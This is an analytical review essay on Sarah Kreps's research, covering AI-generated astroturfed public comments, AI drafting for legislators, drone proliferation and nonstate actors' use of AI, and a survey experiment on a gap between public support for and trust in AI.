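A case from Southern California looks much like the astroturfing that Kreps and Kriner feared. In June 2025, the board of the region's air quality agency voted 7-5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items draw a handful. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five answered, and three of them knew nothing about the emails.

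Five answers are too few to estimate how many of the emails were fake. Takemura also reports, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, that CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign. And the board was under other pressure, including a federal prosecutor's threat to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails or that they swayed the vote, though they may well have swayed it. In North Carolina, where CiviClick ran a campaign for a gas pipeline, two county commissioners answered emails that appeared to come from constituents, but those constituents had not sent them.

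Federal agencies have had similar trouble without AI. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe how anyone could claim on the government's website that a single comment represented up to 999,999 people. Their test raised one official count from 310 to over a million. In September 2026, the government removed the question that allowed this. A month earlier, Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's finding that the listed supporters of a retirement savings rule included dead people, a tactic also used in 2017.

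Published comments on federal rules rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008-2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016-2025, according to Marcum and Paine. Most of the second period came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation, but it seems to be adding to the volume. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as reporting that campaigns on energy projects and environmental rules often use AI, and that some agencies are considering ways to screen it out.

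There is little sign of it elsewhere. The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank unrelated to Cornell's, ran 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings through detection software. Its post *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, which staff had an AI write, reports that 131 were fully human and only two fully AI-generated. But the proceedings covered technical matters that mostly interested companies and trade groups, and astroturfers have little reason to target them.

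In Britain, the flood of AI-written letters seems to come largely from real people. About half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI in some form, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026), which cites The Guardian. Although this is one office's estimate, it points to a problem largely missing from the essay. Even genuine letters are weaker evidence of how much people care when a letter takes only a minute to write.

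### AI for the people who answer the mail

Kreps has also studied whether AI could help legislators' offices keep up. She and Maurice Jakesch, then also at Cornell, ran two experiments on how citizens react to AI-assisted replies from legislators. According to the GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, the replies increased trust because AI allows more personal and responsive answers. Kreps was more cautious in a talk on this research (*Promise and Perils*), saying that offices should disclose their use of AI and that a person should remain accountable for what it writes.

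Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), including Jakesch and Kreps, had 120 participants play legislative staffers and answer constituents' emails with help from AI. Some got suggestions one sentence at a time, and others got a complete draft. Those with complete drafts worked faster and were more satisfied, mainly because they only had to edit. Those with single sentences took longer but felt more in control of what they wrote. An overwhelmed office would naturally choose complete drafts, but they also make it easiest for staff to approve a reply without thinking about the constituent's letter.

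AI can also help offices understand what people write to them. In testimony to a House committee, Neblo (2025) recommended using it to summarize large volumes of citizens' views, alongside the online town halls that he and his colleagues have tested for nineteen years. A good summary could preserve arguments that a count of letters would lose, though fake letters would distort both.

Voters may be less forgiving outside an experiment. British newspapers have criticized MPs for using AI to answer constituents. In *The Slop Gap*, Davey (2026) considers this criticism unfair when the public uses the same tools to write to MPs.

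## Drones, armed groups and public trust in AI

Kreps's work on AI applies an idea from her research on armed drones, that when a weapon gets cheaper and safer for its user, more people acquire it and they use it more readily. She had also surveyed Americans about what makes them accept drone strikes, and she later used the same methods to study what makes them accept AI.

### What armed drones change

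In *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation*, Zenko and Kreps (2014) argued that it matters whether a missile comes from a drone or a piloted aircraft, which generals have often denied. A typical armed drone of the time could watch a target for up to 14 hours, compared with four to six for a piloted aircraft, and fire as soon as an opportunity arose. Most importantly, it put no pilot at risk. Zenko and Kreps saw a moral hazard in this, because leaders are quicker to use force when it carries less risk for them.

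They estimated that the United States had carried out 473 targeted killings away from battlefields since November 2002, about 98% of them with drones. From September 2011, it officially preferred to capture suspects, but they found only three known capture attempts, compared with 194 drone strikes. These figures fit the argument but don't prove it, since nobody knows how many of the strikes the government would have carried out by other means. Senior officials who had served both before and after armed drones arrived provide better evidence, because they overwhelmingly agreed that the threshold for using force had fallen.

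Zenko and Kreps expected governments to use drones to probe rivals in disputed waters, strike across borders and attack opponents at home. They did not expect drones to cause more conventional wars. They wanted the United States to sell advanced armed drones only to countries that committed to basic human rights and to resolving disputes peacefully. They also wanted it to set an example by being more open about its own strikes.

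Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) argued in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* that the effects of drone proliferation depend on the setting. Drones work well against militants who have no air defenses. Surveillance drones might even calm a border dispute by making surprise attacks harder. But an army with good air defenses can shoot drones down, so they would matter little in wars between states. The largest effects might come inside dictatorships, because soldiers have often refused to fire on fellow citizens, and a ruler with drones needs far fewer people willing to do it. Militant groups could also get the precision of a suicide bombing without losing a member.

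The war in Ukraine has made the argument about wars between states outdated. In the journal version, *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote that drones would rarely be "winning weapons." Horowitz now says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine* that millions of drones are "fundamentally transforming the way that countries fight." CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), however, concluded that drones had changed the battlefield gradually and given neither side a decisive edge.

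The 2016 claim covered only the drones of its day, and its authors expected swarms, stealth and speed to change their assessment. But most of the drones that CNAS described were small, had human pilots and were not broadly networked, and their numbers mattered more than their sophistication.

### The argument of "Democratizing Harm"

Cheapness is also the starting point of *Democratizing Harm*, a Brookings report in which Kreps (2021) considers nonstate actors, meaning groups such as terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers that are not part of a government. Her argument has five steps:

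1. Building a nuclear weapon takes money, materials and expertise that only a few states have. AI comes mostly from companies and universities, and much of it is cheap or free.
2. Groups with few resources have the most to gain from a tool that replaces money and skill.
3. Such groups already use commercial drones, hack companies and spread disinformation, and AI could make all three more effective.
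4. Governments cannot enforce a ban on a technology with so many civilian uses.
5. They should therefore limit the damage through software restrictions, technical talent and shared norms.

The evidence for the third step is strongest on drones. Kreps cites a count of 440 armed drone attacks by nonstate groups, nearly all between August 2016 and March 2020. The Islamic State flew about 300 drone missions over Mosul in one month, a third of them armed. Her main case in cyberspace is the 2021 extortion of Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies on the American East Coast. Her third area is AI-generated misinformation, which she had already studied in experiments.

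Few of these cases involved both AI and a nonstate group. People flew the Islamic State's drones, and Kreps does not suggest that the Colonial Pipeline hackers used AI. Her clearest examples of AI use involve governments or forces allied with them, such as Israel's reported killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist with an AI-assisted gun. Her evidence shows that armed groups quickly adopt cheap commercial technology. It was reasonable to forecast that they would do the same with AI, but this had not yet been established.

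Kreps gives several reasons for doubting a ban on autonomous weapons. All countries might be better off with one, but each has an incentive to build the weapons first in case others cheat. Inspectors would also struggle, because some drones can fly with or without a human operator, and it is hard to tell afterward which mode someone used. The countries most likely to sign are also the least likely to cause trouble. Finally, she thinks that precise machines might spare civilians, and points out that the Iranian scientist's wife survived although she was sitting beside him, but a single assassination is very weak evidence.

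Her case against a ban is weakest on armed groups. Terrorists won't obey a treaty, but she concedes that they won't obey norms either. She defends norms partly because they could make it harder for harmful technology to pass from states to such groups, but a treaty could do that too, and probably better.

### How the forecast has held up

The forecast has been most accurate about cyberattacks. Kreps expected hackers outside governments to start using AI, and by 2026 some were at least trying to.

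Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, influence campaigns and conventional weapons. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, quotes Anthropic as naming "state-backed hackers, criminal groups and individual hacktivists" among the culprits. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and, as Martin notes, gave no overall figures, so the cases don't show how common such misuse is.

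One of those cases was a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defense organizations. Anthropic said the activity matched that of a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Kreps feared that AI would give nonstate groups an advantage over states, but whether it does depends on which side gains more, and spy agencies can use the same tools.

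States used autonomous drones before armed groups did. Kreps wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet used a fully autonomous drone to attack a target, although she discussed a UN report on Libya that left the question open. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, around 2024. Such weapons also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

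Autonomous attacks still appear to be rare. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* gives one reason. The best AI models need more computing power than a drone can carry, and an enemy can jam its link to a remote computer. Smaller models can run on the drone but can do less.

Kreps mostly imagined armed groups buying or adapting AI products, but they may also be able to use AI to do the engineering. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that a Russian group used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones. Anthropic stopped the group while it was still trying to develop the swarm. If AI coding tools can replace scarce engineers, armed groups will face a lower barrier to entry than Kreps expected.

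### Have governments and companies tried the remedies?

Diplomats are still discussing a treaty, as Kreps predicted. In November 2026, a UN conference agreed to work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. The outcome supports her claim that a ban would be hard to get, but it doesn't show whether a ban would work.

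Kreps favors norms that keep humans in charge of lethal decisions, but such norms have made little progress. Autonomous drones have already killed people, and Russia and the United States both want fewer restrictions on developing them.

Drone makers have tried using software to limit where their drones can fly. DJI, the largest, built no-fly zones into its drones for years, but in January 2025 it replaced them in the United States with warnings that the operator can dismiss. Software limits do more to stop careless hobbyists than determined attackers, who can alter the software or build a drone without it.

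AI companies can apply a similar idea by watching for misuse and closing accounts, as Anthropic does. This can stop a company's customers, but not someone who runs an open model on their own computer. *Democratizing Harm* does not discuss this remedy, perhaps because few people in 2021 used powerful AI through a company's servers.

The talent remedy is the hardest to judge. Kreps pointed to a bill, then before Congress, that would have authorized $190 billion for American technology. A successor became law in 2022 as the CHIPS and Science Act. More engineers and better research may well help defenders, but their effect on armed groups would be very hard to isolate.

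### What people accept and what they trust

Public opinion can limit what democratic governments do with drones or AI, but polls can easily mismeasure it. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Kreps described an experiment on the wording of drone polls. Pollsters usually asked about strikes on "suspected terrorists," and most Americans approved. In her experiment, about 52% supported strikes when the question raised no doubts about them. Support fell to between 27% and 29% when the question mentioned that strikes might hit civilians or people who weren't combatants. Doubts about legal authorization made no significant difference.

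Kreps and the doctoral students Paul Lushenko and Shyam Raman found that armed drone strikes got more public support when an organization such as the UN backed them (Hanchett, 2022, *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare*). This need not contradict the earlier result, because people may value the UN's approval without being much troubled by a legal dispute.

For *Exploring the artificial intelligence "trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), including Lushenko and Rao, surveyed 1,008 Americans in October 2022. They suspected that people support AI technologies more than they trust them, much as many people use social media despite worrying about privacy. They tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge scenarios whose features vary at random. These scenarios had four features:

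- The use was armed drones, general surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars or social media content moderation.
- Control lay with a human, with a machine, or with a system that could switch between them.
- The system was right 85%, 90% or 99% of the time.
- Government agencies, private industry or the users themselves regulated it.

This gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 possible scenarios. One might describe a police surveillance system that runs without human control, is right 90% of the time and is regulated by private industry. Respondents rated how much they supported and trusted each use on a scale from 1 to 5. The article reports four scenarios per person, but 5,040 ratings from 1,008 people works out to five each.

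The effect of a feature is a difference between two averages. For accuracy, it is

effect of 99% accuracy = average rating of all 99% scenarios − average rating of all 85% scenarios.

Because the other features vary at random, their influences cancel out. Researchers call the result the average marginal component effect. Here it was 0.39 points for support and 0.37 for trust, the largest effects in the experiment. Replacing human control with full autonomy lowered support by 0.13 points and trust by 0.11. Neither shared control nor the choice of regulator made a significant difference.

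The results for the five uses, with the gaps converted to the 1-5 scale, were:

| Use | Support minus trust | Support compared with cars | Trust compared with cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police surveillance | 0.24 | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| Armed drones | 0.22 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Self-driving cars | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| General surgery | 0.19 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Content moderation | 0.18 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

All five gaps between support and trust were statistically significant. Only police surveillance differed significantly from cars in support or trust.

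### Is it a paradox?

The gap between support and trust is real but small. The published regression implies an average of about 3.5 for support and 3.3 for trust. Both are slightly above the neutral midpoint of 3, so the averages don't show distrust. A gap of this size would appear if one person in five rated their support a point higher than their trust and everyone else rated the two equally. A true paradox requires people who support a use while distrusting it, and Kreps and colleagues did not report how many respondents did both.

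The gap between support and trust was also about as large when a human had full control (0.21) as when a machine did (0.20). Perhaps people agree more easily with the word "support" than with "trust," whatever the technology. The human-controlled scenarios were not a clean test of this, because the researchers had introduced every scenario as an application of AI. A clean test would have asked the same two questions about ordinary surgery or police work.

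Supporting a technology is also different from using it. The researchers defined the paradox as a willingness to "support or use" AI that people do not trust, but they deliberately did not ask about use, so the study does not show who would get into a self-driving car. Respondents can support police surveillance in a survey without giving anything up, and few of them will ever operate a drone.

The four features together explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings. Most of the variation came from differences between people and from chance. Men and people with more education were more supportive and trusting, and conservatives were slightly less so. Both ratings fell by 0.008 points with each additional year of age, or about a third of a point over 40 years.

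### Why support something you don't trust?

To look for reasons, Kreps and colleagues ran another experiment. Six groups each read about AI that either helped or replaced human judgment in drones, cars or content moderation, while a control group read only that advances in AI had led to new technologies. All six descriptions lowered support and trust compared with the control. The description of AI replacing human content moderators lowered both the most, by about 18%.

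People viewed AI in drones more favorably when it replaced human judgment than when it assisted it, although full autonomy had lowered support in the conjoint experiment. The researchers wondered whether respondents misunderstood how drones work or were more open to autonomous weapons than scholars assume. The conjoint result was also an average over five uses, so drones could be an exception.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with five possible reasons for supporting the technology:

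- They might miss out if others used it and they did not.
- Its benefits outweighed its risks.
- It was an efficient substitute for human work.
- Safeguards would improve in the future.
- Its workings were transparent.

The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through each belief. For example, if reading about AI moderators lowers a belief by 0.5 points, and each point of that belief is associated with 0.2 points more support, the indirect effect is −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1 points. If support falls by 0.66 points in total, that belief accounts for about 15% of the fall. Every belief except transparency had a statistically significant indirect effect, accounting for between 12% and 15.9% of the total effect.

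But the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions, not the respondents' beliefs. Someone who dislikes social media companies might reject both the technology and every favorable statement about it, and the analysis would then treat rejecting the statements as a cause of rejecting the technology. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge this criticism of the method.

A more basic problem is that the researchers ran the analysis only for AI that replaces human content moderators. The analysis may help explain why people like that use less than AI in general, but it does not explain why support exceeds trust, a paradox the researchers say this experiment did not directly study. Fear of missing out and hope for better safeguards are plausible but untested explanations for that paradox.

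### Evidence since 2022

Americans' attitudes still looked mixed in a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025. Half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, but 73% would let it help them at least a little with everyday tasks. These results are closer to the paradox than the small gap in the 2022 ratings, though a person can be concerned about AI's effect on society and still trust it to draft an email.

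*Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) surveyed 3,235 people in Britain and Japan in November 2024. In both countries, people who trusted their government, university scientists and other people also tended to trust AI. People who were optimistic about AI's benefits also tended to trust it more, while fear was linked to lower trust, more strongly in Britain than in Japan. These are correlations, so a generally trusting personality could account for some of them.

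Their result and Kreps and colleagues' finding that the choice of regulator made no difference can both hold, because a conjoint effect is an average over all respondents. If government regulation reassures people who trust the government and worries people who don't, the two reactions can cancel out. A government that wants the public to accept an AI system could therefore learn little from the average, and would need to know how its critics react.
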